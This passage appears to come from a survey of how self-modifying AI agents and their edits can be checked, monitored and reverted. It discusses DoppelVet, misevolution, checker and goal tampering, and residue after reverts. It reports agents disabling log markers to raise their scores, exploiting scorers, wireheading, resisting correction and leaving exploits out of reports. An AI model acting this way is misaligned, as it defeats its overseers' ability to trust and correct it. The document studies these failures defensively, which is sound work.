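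*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filtering data by meaning may be insufficient. Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observes that this requires knowing which trait to look for. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest examining gradients, which describe how each example would change the weights. They gave a teacher model a trait by adding a vector to its internal activity, and found that the gradients of its data correlated with that vector. A checker might therefore learn something about an update from its direction, even if the text reveals nothing.

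### Verifier-equivalent edits

A checker can run an edited agent instead of reading the edit, but the checker still has only what the test records. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The system's existing checker receives only the task reward and the number of steps. In one version, four possible edits all earned a reward of 50 in 5 steps, but two had a safety score of 50 and the other two had a safety score of 0.

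Duan and colleagues call edits like these verifier-equivalent. Let r(u) be the complete list of values that the checker receives when the system runs with edit u on a fixed set of tasks, from a fixed starting state. Edits u and v are verifier-equivalent if

r(u) = r(v)

It follows that for any rule g by which the checker might decide,

g(r(u)) = g(r(v))

If r(u) and r(v) are equal, a rule that uses only these values must give the same answer for edits u and v. Recalibrating the values with some function c cannot separate the edits, because c(r(u)) and c(r(v)) are also equal. A stricter pass mark would accept both or reject both.

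For the purchasing agent, one edit might read "confirm the order with the owner, then place it" and another "place the order, then confirm it with the owner". If the simulated owner always says yes, both versions buy the same goods at the same price in the same number of steps. A statistical test on these values cannot tell the versions apart, however many orders it samples, because their scores are equal. If the company knew that the sequence mattered, it could distinguish them by recording the sequence of the agent's actions or by adding a task in which the owner says no.

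DoppelVet looks for such differences by constructing a second edit to compare with the proposed one:

1. It runs the proposed edit on a copy of the agent and records every value that the existing checker uses.
2. It generates alternatives. For small programs, it can try every possible edit. For a written memory, a generator changes one detail of the procedure, such as what the agent must do before using a tool.
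3. It runs each alternative on the same tasks from the same state, and keeps only those with exactly the same recorded values.
4. From these it selects the one whose visible behaviour differs most from that of the proposed edit. In conversations, half of this measure depends on the sequence of tools and half on the full transcript.
5. It shows both runs to a language model and asks whether the proposed edit introduces a significant safety risk compared with the alternative.
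6. It asks again with the runs in the opposite order and averages the two scores, because a language model's judgement can depend on which run it sees first.

If the model gives the confirm-afterwards edit a risk of 70 when it comes first and 50 when it comes second, the average is 60. DoppelVet approves an edit if its average risk is below one threshold and rejects it if the average is above a higher one. It abstains if the average falls in between or the two orders lead to conflicting verdicts. An approved edit must also pass fixed checks before the system installs it.

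### What the comparison achieves

Duan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges, first with the proposed edit alone and then with the comparison. AUC here is the chance that a judge gives a harmful edit a higher risk score than a safe one.

| Judge | Simulated worlds, edit alone | Simulated worlds, comparison | Customer service, edit alone | Customer service, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
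| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.651 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

The comparison did little to help the strongest models in the simulated worlds, because they could already spot the harm in a full record of one run. It helped them more in the customer-service conversations. With Qwen2.5-32B as judge, DoppelVet accepted 226 of 260 safe edits and 10 of 186 harmful ones in the simulated worlds.

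Duan and colleagues then let 464 programs in the simulated worlds update themselves ten times. Under the original acceptance rule, 30.39% of the programs fell below their initial safety performance at some point. With DoppelVet, two programs (0.43%) did, and both had recovered by the end. Methods without the comparison achieved much of this improvement, as the share fell to 10.78% when a judge examined each edit alone and to 6.68% with four separate critics. DoppelVet kept 89.58% of the safe updates it had the chance to adopt.

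Most of DoppelVet's compute goes to running the alternatives. With N alternatives and m test tasks, it needs about N × m runs, plus two calls to the judge. For the purchasing agent, 20 alternatives and 50 simulated orders would require 1,000 runs, which would take almost 17 hours if they ran one after another at one minute each.

The best results come from small, deterministic worlds in which the software could try every possible program. Outside them, an exact match is harder to get. If the purchasing agent's costs vary slightly between runs, two edits may almost never produce identical records. When DoppelVet finds no alternative that matches the records and behaves differently, it abstains and leaves the agent unchanged, so the company may lose a good edit.

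The evidence for written memories is also weaker than the table suggests. In the customer-service test, Duan and colleagues compared each candidate with a memory-free run that they already knew had followed the rules. An alternative that a checker generates itself comes with no such guarantee. When they generated alternatives automatically, 168 of 364 pairs matched exactly, and the two memories differed in safety in 28 of those. DoppelVet chose the safer one in 17 of the 28, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. In new conversations, the memories it chose led to 34 rule violations in 176 conversations, compared with 40 for the original checker's choices.

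Preferring one edit to another also doesn't show that it is safe. If one version of the purchasing agent tells the owner about an order after an hour and the other after a day, the first may be preferred even though both buy without permission. Duan and colleagues state this limit, and DoppelVet never automatically installs the alternative when it rejects a proposed program.

### Measured declines in safety

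The workflow that wrote three answers was part of a broader study by Shao and colleagues of "misevolution", their term for harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself. They looked for these changes in models, memories, tools and workflows.

The largest drop in refusals came from memory. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving programming problems and summarising the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9%. The comparison was between this memory and no memory, so it doesn't show whether the drop came from the content of the strategies or from adding text to the input.

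Another experiment showed how suddenly a memory can change behaviour. A simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. A check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and came to associate refunds with success.

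Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. The Absolute Zero method trains a model on coding problems it invents. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after this training, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting rate. Hidden traits in the data or ordinary forgetting could contribute to such a decline. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a single pass of fine-tuning on harmless data made two models more willing to answer harmful requests.

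A tool that is harmless in the task it was written for can be unsafe in the next. In each of 25 test cases, an agent first had a routine task for which it could write a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to write files outside its folder. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the later tasks. There is no earlier score to compare this figure with.

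Pu and colleagues' October 2026 survey collects similar results from that year. In one experiment, a web agent that remembered carrying out harmless tasks became more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing requests made it less likely to take unsafe actions, but also made it refuse legitimate requests. PASB, a test of agents with memory, found that agents that stored users' claims agreed with users more readily in new sessions. SEABench found that changes to the software around a model could improve task performance while causing safety failures later.

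The survey also describes an attack on Hyperagents, the system that can edit its own procedure for proposing edits. Roesner and Kohno added tasks to its benchmark that used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects because no independent party has vouched for them. The system solved these tasks by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They kept doing this after more rounds on a clean benchmark, probably because skipping the check did not lower their scores.

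## Edits to the goal or to the checker

An agent that can edit its checker, or the criterion the checker applies, can get a bad edit approved by changing what counts as passing.

### When the old and new criteria disagree

Suppose the owner of the purchasing agent judges edits by their monthly cost. Each question from the agent takes up $2 of her working time, and to this she adds whatever she loses on goods she didn't want. The agent proposes a simpler criterion, the number of questions. A month's trial with two copies of the agent gives these results:

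| Spending limit | Questions asked | Lost on unwanted goods | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 40 | $20 | $100 |
| $500 | 4 | $300 | $308 |

The higher limit fails the old criterion because it triples the cost, but it passes the new one because the number of questions falls from 40 to 4.

Whether the checker accepts the new criterion depends on how far ahead it looks. Changing the criterion has no immediate effect on purchases, since the limit is still $50 and the cost still $100. A checker that looks only at immediate effects and lets ties through would therefore accept the new criterion, and the higher limit would then pass under it. Together the two edits cost the owner $208 a month. A checker that applied the old criterion to the whole sequence would reject it and stop at the first edit.

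The new criterion would approve its own adoption, but this is no evidence in its favour, because a rule that approves everything would also approve itself. Here, each criterion would reject a switch to the other. The old criterion's rejection doesn't prove that the new one is worse, either. If delays to orders waiting for the owner's answers cost the company another $400 a month, she would do better to count questions than to use a cost that leaves out those delays.

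### Judging a new goal by the present one

The target theorem of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires it to prove that a new utility function is useful according to the current one before adopting it. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that don't search for proofs. An agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value, judged by its current utility function, will not modify itself at all.

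But an agent that judges new goals by its present goal may still replace it. Suppose a supplier offers a discount of $300 a month to any agent that judges edits only by the number of questions. By the old criterion, switching and then raising the limit would cost $8 a month instead of $100, so the agent would give up that criterion. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied offers of this kind in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). In their "Simpleton Gambit", an agent can get something it values by turning itself into a simpleton.

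In Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can die. The paper also gives agents a "delusion box" that lets them control their own inputs. The box undermines the utility functions of agents that seek reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions. Only the agent that seeks knowledge behaves as intended. An agent with such a box can leave its goal unchanged and alter the evidence that the goal has been met.

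*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what a self-modifying agent would do if nobody rewarded or punished the edits themselves. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and either its next policy (the rule by which it will act) or its next utility function. Whether it keeps its goal depends on whether it foresees how an edit will change its behaviour, and on which utility function it uses to judge the future.

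Let h be the history so far, a the agent's choice, including any edit, and h′ the history after the environment has responded. The present utility function and policy are u_now and π, and the edit replaces them with u_next and π_next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts compared with this one. V is the value of continuing under the policy named in it. The three kinds of agent calculate the value Q of a choice as follows:

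- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π_next) ]

The hedonistic agent scores each later step by whatever utility function it will have by then. The other two keep using u_now throughout.

Suppose the purchasing agent earns 0.8 per step by its present utility function and γ is 0.9. It could install a function that always returns 1. The new function would score every purchase the same, and the agent's purchases would earn only 0.1 per step by the present function.

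| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Refuses |

Keeping the goal is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. If the goal is changed, the hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on buying as before, so it values the change at 8 too. The realistic agent expects 0.8 now and 0.1 at every later step, which is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.7.

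Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to always choose the utility function that returns 1, because no future can score higher. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. In the worst case, such an agent's only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving that score. They also prove that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whatever edit comes with it. Such an agent may therefore damage itself by accident.

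A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that perform equally well under its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. This is true no matter how the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's result depends on requiring a strict gain before the agent modifies itself, and under that requirement even an ignorant agent would not modify itself.

A realistic agent is safe only if its original goal is right. If the owner discovers that her criterion should have included delays, the agent will resist the correction, because the change is a loss by its present goal. It may also stop trying options that look worse than the best one it knows, even though it could learn from them. Everitt and colleagues list both problems, and add that their theorem doesn't rule out tampering with evidence. A realistic chess agent has no reason to change its utility function,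 but it might alter the chess program to report wins. The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't react to edits, so it doesn't cover the supplier's discount.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

The result for realistic agents also requires an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this requirement. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the value of its choice is within ε of the best available. If it can't modify itself, it never loses more than ε by choosing badly. If it can, its expected loss from step t onwards may be as high as

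min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The second term is the most any agent can lose. The first grows exponentially with t because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, and the agent can overlook it if that is at most ε. With an ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. The purchasing agent could save a trivial amount today by installing a routine that will fail completely at step 67, and by its own calculation the mistake would be small. A more patient agent, with a γ of 0.99, could also lose everything, but not before about step 918.

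Errors in the goal are less dangerous in this model. Suppose an agent always chooses the best action according to its utility function, but the function is wrong by up to ε at each step. Tětek and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, and that this loss doesn't grow over time. The agent still chooses the best actions for a nearly correct goal, and it has no reason to replace that goal with a less accurate one.

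These worst cases assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody corrects it. An agent that passes the ε test at the start may fail it badly later, but at any step where it still passes, it loses at most ε. Repeating the test from outside could therefore catch a decline that the first test allowed. How much the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the owner cares as little about next year as the discounting implies, she loses almost nothing. But the loss is real if designers introduced discounting because long-range planning takes too much computation.

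### Goals whose terms stop applying

An edit can change a goal without altering its text. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for edits to an agent's ontology, the set of things and states it uses to model the world. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal that refers to things in the old ontology may no longer have a definite meaning, and the agent can't plan until something restores that meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

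For example, the purchasing agent's goal might include asking before it spends more than $50 with one supplier in a day. Its model of the world at first just lists suppliers, but it later learns that one of them is a marketplace with hundreds of sellers. Suppose it then wants to place $40 orders with two of those sellers on the same day. If the marketplace counts as one supplier, the agent has to ask first, but if each seller counts separately, it doesn't. The change to its model has made the goal ambiguous.

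The old criterion doesn't resolve this, because it gives no score for states described in the new terms. Somebody has to translate it first, and the translation determines whether the agent asks about the $80. A checker that compares versions of the goal line by line would detect no edit, so the owner would need to treat a new model of the world as a possible change of goal and test the agent on cases where old terms could apply in more than one way.

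### What has to stay fixed, and for how long

Both the old-criterion rule and the comparison of translations need a standard that stays fixed during the evaluation, a requirement Koch calls local evaluative closure. Koch uses the term evaluative lock for cases where the edit being evaluated changes the standard itself. If the old criterion authorises its replacement, the change is valid by the old criterion. If another criterion authorises it, someone has to state that criterion and explain how it relates to the old one.

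Koch describes three ways a criterion can still change. The environment may gradually reshape it without anyone deciding to change it. A person may commit to an experience, knowing that it will alter their preferences in ways they can't predict. A system that can be copied may try the new criterion on a copy and judge the results by the old one. The owner could do this by letting a copy of the purchasing agent count questions for a month and then adding up the costs. Each route starts from some standard, so any guarantee about the change is relative to that standard.

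Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that every modification depends on something outside it that stays the same. Perrier calls this the supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. If a system can modify the supplement too, Perrier argues, nothing unconditionally makes it the same system from one version to the next.

Perrier expresses this in algebra. The system's possible states form the basis of a vector space, and three operators act on it. U updates the system, D distinguishes its features from one another, and R produces its description of itself. The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU is zero if the order of the two operations makes no difference. A supplement is anything that commutes with U. If R consists of sums and products of D and operators that commute with U, then

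[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …

for some operators A₁, B₁ and so on. So if updating and distinguishing don't commute, updating and self-description usually don't either, unless the terms on the right cancel out.

The theorem is correct, but it is the product rule for commutators and adds little to its assumptions. Perrier assumes that [U, D] is not zero, to represent an update that changes how the system tells things apart, and that the self-description depends on D. In the simplest case, where R equals D, the conclusion repeats the first assumption.

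If an update U and a reading D don't commute, that alone isn't enough to distinguish an edit to the checker from an ordinary edit. Suppose the purchasing agent has three states: a $50 limit, a $500 limit and suspended. U swaps the two limits and leaves a suspended agent alone. D multiplies each state by the limit it reads there, which is 50, 500 or 0. Starting from the $50 state, reading and then updating gives 50 times the $500 state, while updating and then reading gives 500 times the $500 state. U and D therefore don't commute, even though U changed only the limit and not how D reads it.

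In this example, let Π be the operator that keeps the suspended state and removes the other two. Π commutes with U and D, and also with R if R equals D, so the system has an unconditional identity by Perrier's own definition. The relevant corollary shows only that an operator like Π must also commute with [U, D], and Perrier acknowledges there that this doesn't rule out such an operator. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes strong self-modification as the regime in which no such operator exists unconditionally, which the algebra doesn't prove.

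The informal argument is more persuasive than the algebra. Whatever carries out a change must stay the same at least until the change is complete. This agrees with Koch, but it doesn't require any part of a system to stay fixed forever. Each of Milawa's proof checkers approved a new checker, which then replaced it. The owner needs a checker that stays the same while it judges its successor, and a separate reason to trust the checker's standard.

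### Tampering with the evidence

An edit can also change a verdict without changing the criterion or the checker's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that edits coding agents and tests the results. They wanted to reduce agents' false claims to have used a tool, such as a testing program. Their scoring function detected these claims using markers in the agent's logs. One variant disabled the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The function could then no longer detect false claims, so it gave the variant a higher score even though the edit hadn't solved the problem.

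A protected layer that contained only the scoring function would have allowed this edit. The layer has to cover everything the verdict depends on, including the test tasks, the reference answers and the software that writes the logs. In the purchasing example, the owner calculates losses from a record of unwanted goods. If the agent maintains that record, it can improve its score by leaving items out.

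Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent with a protected layer of this broader kind. The agent may edit its "genome", which is meant to hold anything it might legitimately want to change: prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and its procedure for proposing edits. It can't write to the "kernel", which is meant to hold anything that would let it change its own grade: the scorers, hidden test data, the archive of versions and the budget. The kernel records the agent's tool calls itself and reruns its solutions in a fresh sandbox, so the agent would gain nothing by disabling markers in its own logs.

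An edit to the genome has to pass these checks:

1. It changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte.
2. The edited agent's score falls by no more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of which is held out.
3. It costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
4. If its score rises by more than 0.3, the system holds the edit for a person to review, since such a large gain may be a sign of a fault.

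The second check allows small losses because scores are noisy. If each edit is compared only with the version before it, ten edits in a row could each pass and together lower the score by up to 0.3.

Only one edit that the system derived from its own experience has gone through the full procedure. It added four lessons to the playbook, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had already covered. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the held-out set, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the edit. All the system's scientific results therefore came from the original genome. One rejection shows that the cost limit works, but provides little evidence of how well the gate would separate good edits from bad ones.

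Fixed grading didn't prevent the agents from exploiting the grading rules. Ganesan reports four cases. In one, agents had to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, and they cut the parameter count from five to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. In another, agents searched telescope data for planets passing in front of stars. The scorer didn't limit claims based on a single dip in brightness, and one agent submitted 240 of them. In eight of the 39 runs that beat their starting score, at least part of the gain came from a scorer that Ganesan later corrected. No agent altered a scorer. Ganesan also saw no attempt to read the hidden data or leave the sandbox, but did not search the records systematically.

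In a more autonomous mode, the agent chooses a research problem and writes the scorer itself. The kernel first runs this scorer on cases with known answers. A second agent then tries to get invalid solutions past it, and a third, which never sees the scorer, checks the final result. In one of three runs, the scorer gave better scores to worse solutions. All these checks missed the error because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions, but not whether better solutions got better scores. Protecting this scorer from edits would have preserved the mistake.

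### Comparing an old evaluator with a new one

When someone changes an evaluator, later scores can rise because the agent has improved or because the standard has become easier. Pu and colleagues cite research in which graders became more permissive while the systems they graded did not improve. One remedy is to rescore earlier candidates under the revised criteria, which makes old and new scores comparable. Suppose the current purchasing agent scores 0.70 under the old evaluator and 0.78 under the new one. If the next version scores 0.80 under the new evaluator, 0.02 of the 0.10 rise comes from improvement and 0.08 from the change of standard.

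A fuller comparison involves running both evaluators on the same fixed set of proposed edits and examining each verdict. Suppose the company has kept 200 edits that the purchasing agent proposed.

| | New evaluator approves | New evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator approves | 55 | 5 |
| Old evaluator rejects | 25 | 115 |

The new evaluator approves 80 edits and the old one 60, but these counts don't show which is better. The owner can examine the 30 edits on which the two evaluators disagree. If she finds that 20 of the 25 newly approved edits are good and all five of the newly rejected ones are bad, the new evaluator has corrected 25 mistakes and introduced five. Her judgement is then the further criterion that Koch says someone has to make explicit. She may still keep the old evaluator if one of the five new mistakes would let the agent spend $10,000 without asking.

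The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both evaluators make, since she looks only at disagreements. Checking a random sample of the other 170 edits would help. A harder problem is that agents produced all 200 candidates under the old evaluator. If no agent tampered with the logs, an evaluator vulnerable to tampering may agree with a sound one on all 200. The difference would appear only after agents began aiming for high scores under the new evaluator. She could add deliberate attacks to the frozen set, like those Ganesan's second agent devised, but this would cover only attacks that someone has thought of.

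A similar method applies to the procedure that proposes edits. Pu and colleagues recommend starting the original and revised procedures from the same agent, giving each the same total resources, and using the same evaluation to compare the edits they produce. Otherwise, the revised procedure may look better because it started from a better agent or had more computing time.

### If the checker can never improve

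A checker that nobody may change keeps all its mistakes. In the Infinity Machine, Ganesan stopped the four exploits by changing the scorers by hand. Without those changes, the exploits would have kept earning high scores. The planet search was on its fifth version of the rules by the end.

Even a scorer without errors can become useless as the agent improves. One task was to reduce the energy that a chip design uses for each basic arithmetic operation. The original design used 578.9 femtojoules, and Ganesan first set the scale so that 289 earned the top score. Both agents in the first round beat 289 on their first attempt, so further savings earned nothing. One later agent returned the design it had received unchanged. Ganesan cancelled the session and moved the top score to 100 femtojoules, and the agents eventually reached 128.8. On the original scale, 128.8 would have scored the same as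 289.

The company could allow only changes that make its checker stricter. An edit would then have to pass the old test and an additional one, so no change to the checker could let through anything the original would have stopped. This rule suits a limit such as "never spend more than $100 without approval". But under it, the agent could never correct a test that rejects good edits, or remove an addition that turned out to be a mistake.

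If all other changes are left to a person, as the Infinity Machine does for its kernel, a fault can be corrected, but only if that person notices it. In two of Ganesan's four cases, the agents' reports described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. The result on realistic agents gives a reason not to count on such reports. An agent that truly pursued the faulty score would expect to lose from the repair, so it would have a reason to leave the exploit out of its report.

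## Adopting, monitoring and reverting an edit

A checker can approve an edit that later turns out badly. After a month, the purchasing agent's owner may decide that the $500 limit costs her too much and change the line back to $50. While the higher limit applied, the agent wrote notes about what she accepts, saved a routine for reordering chairs and produced records that the company may use for retraining. These may keep some of the new behaviour going after she restores the text. The change that remains after a revert is the edit's residue.

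### What to record when an edit takes effect

To undo an edit, the owner needs more than a copy of the old line. For the purchasing agent, a useful record would contain:

1. Both versions of every changed file, with the names of whoever proposed and approved the change.
2. The test results that justified the approval.
3. A snapshot like the one used for testing, taken at the moment of activation and including saved routines and weights.
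4. The agent's answers to a fixed set of test orders just before activation. Without these, she can't tell whether a later revert has worked.
5. From then on, a label on everything the agent stores, naming the edits in force and the earlier entries it drew on.

With the third item, she can put the agent back exactly as it was, but she would lose everything useful it learned that month, such as a supplier's new address. The labels let her make a more selective repair. Suppose the agent wrote 60 notes during the month, 12 of them about purchases it made without asking. She can delete those 12 and keep the rest, though neither this nor a full restore reverses the purchases. If the agent also wrote a summary of all 60, someone has to rewrite it from the remaining 48. If the company has retrained the model on that month's records, it needs to restore the old weights and remove those records from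 the next training set, or the next round of training may bring the habit back.

Chen and colleagues point out that one successful route is enough to show that an attack works, but a recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again. For example, if the payment system blocks a $300 order, the note that led to the order is still in memory. In their survey of 683 papers, they found little evidence on how to repair whatever was derived from a bad update, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

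Delay makes the repair harder, because the agent keeps building on what it stored. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer is updated. If the agent writes memories every day, a monthly review of its instruction file is too infrequent. Tallam also recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with a fixed baseline, because small edits that each look acceptable can add up to a change nobody approved.

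### An experiment with reverting a self-description

Tallam tested whether behaviour returns to normal when someone restores an agent's self-description. The experiment adds a phase to the earlier comparison between a careful self-description and a decisive one. In this phase, the agent ran on the decisive description, received five messages from users and chose what to remember. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the agent's memory.

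The agent (GPT-4.1 mini) answered the same five problems as before under four conditions, and a larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. The trait score measures how strongly an answer shows the style specified in the edit.

| Condition | Favours action | Thoroughness | Uncertainty | Trait | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
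| Decisive description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description and memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The trait score fell only to 5.4 after the revert. Tallam expresses the residue as a share of the original change, called the hysteresis ratio:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the shift remained after the revert. The agent's fit with its current description also dropped from 7.0 to 3.6, so it no longer matched its own file. An owner who checked only the file would have concluded that the revert had worked.

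The experiment doesn't show that the edit caused this residue, because the five messages also asked for speed. One said that the team hates long analysis, and another asked the agent to lead with what to do, not with caveats. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might also have scored 5.4 after the same messages, but no condition tested this. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's owner complains about interruptions while the higher limit is in force, the agent may ask less often after the revert because it remembers her complaint, and she might not want to undo that change.

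The edit alone had raised the trait score to its maximum of 7.0, so the score could not show any further effect of the memory. The 0.68 figure is rough even for this agent, because it comes from five problems, one model family and a judge from the same company.

### A second test with neutral memories

Tallam then ran a pilot that removed two of these weaknesses. It used two models from different companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and replaced the judge with measures of how different two texts are. Each model answered ten security problems three times under each of the four conditions, giving 240 answers. The memory was a fixed list of 50 short technical questions and answers that were unrelated to the problems and contained no requests for speed.

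The main measure compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It is 0 when two texts' embeddings point in the same direction, and grows as the directions diverge. Tallam measured how far each answer was from the corresponding control answer, which the model gave with the original description and no memory.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini: distance | GPT-4o mini: characters | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Claude Haiku 4.5: characters |
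|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited description | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited description and memory | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

For each problem, Tallam divided the distance after the revert by the distance with the edit and memory. The average ratio was 0.784 for GPT-4o mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are well above the 0.30 threshold that Tallam reports setting two days before the run. A second measure, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, gave 0.917 and 0.954, but it is sensitive to differences in length.

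The pilot's main weakness, which Tallam states, is that no condition both restores the description and clears the memory. The pilot therefore can't distinguish residue from the effect of adding any text to the model's input. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the answers after the revert were further from the control than the answers with the edit alone.

A more basic problem is that the remaining distance can't be residue from the edit. The 50 items were the same whichever description was in force, and neither model wrote any of them. After the revert, each model therefore received the original description plus the 50 items, just as a never-edited agent with the same memory would have. The answer lengths suggest a simpler explanation, since GPT-4o mini wrote about a third as much with the 50 brief answers in its input as it did without them. The control was also compared only with itself, so the pilot's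 results don't include how far apart two answers from an unchanged agent would be.

Tallam describes a larger planned study, with 2,700 answers from three models, that adds one condition with cleared memory and another with meaningless filler of the same length. These conditions could show whether the memory changes the answers and whether its content matters. Isolating the effects that remain after an edit is reverted would also require memories that an agent writes while the edit is in force.

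The purchasing agent's owner could run such a test on copies. One copy handles a simulated month of orders with the $500 limit, another handles the same month with the $50 limit, and each writes its own memory. She then gives both copies the $50 limit and the same 100 orders, each between $50 and $500. Suppose the first copy buys 30 items without asking and the second buys 10. The residue is the difference, 20 purchases. If a third copy with an empty memory buys 2, then ordinary experience accounts for 8 of the second copy's 10 purchases, and reverting the edit would not remove those.

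### Keeping updates only on measured evidence

An owner can limit how much she will have to undo by adopting each edit on probation. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, describe software that does this for rules an agent writes for itself. The agent can't edit the evaluator, the stored test cases or the record of decisions. The software works in four steps:

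1. Detect: it scores the agent's work after every turn and looks for stalled progress or a sharp drop.
2. Notice: it leaves a report of the problem in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. Heal: the agent reads the report and writes a rule meant to prevent the failure.
4. Validate: the rule applies provisionally while the software tests it, and becomes permanent only if it passes.

Where possible, the test replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two "protected" sessions in which its behaviour scored well. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one failed session and must not lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. For each rule it keeps, the software records the case, the measure and the improvement that justified it. It also periodically retests the whole set of rules, in case they interfere with one another.

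Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models on simulated apps, command-line tasks and customer service. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules based on replays, and 211 of these (55%) had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A checker that tested only the original failure would have kept all 211. The replays may have missed other damaging rules, because each test included at most two protected sessions. Some of the 211 may be false alarms, since an agent's score can fall by 0.05 by chance.

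The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. With GPT-5.6 Terra on the simulated apps, for example, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of testing rules before keeping them. Tayebati and colleagues designed a version that keeps every rule immediately, but did not run it.

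When replay is impossible, the harness uses a much weaker test. It checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least 5 percentage points less frequent. If it has no earlier record of the failure, it assumes that the failure happened every time, so a single session without the failure is enough for the rule to pass. If a failure actually occurs in half of all sessions and the new rule does nothing, the chance of seeing the failure in all three sessions is 1 in 8, so the useless rule passes 7 times in 8. On the command-line tasks, which the harness could not replay, it rejected no rules.

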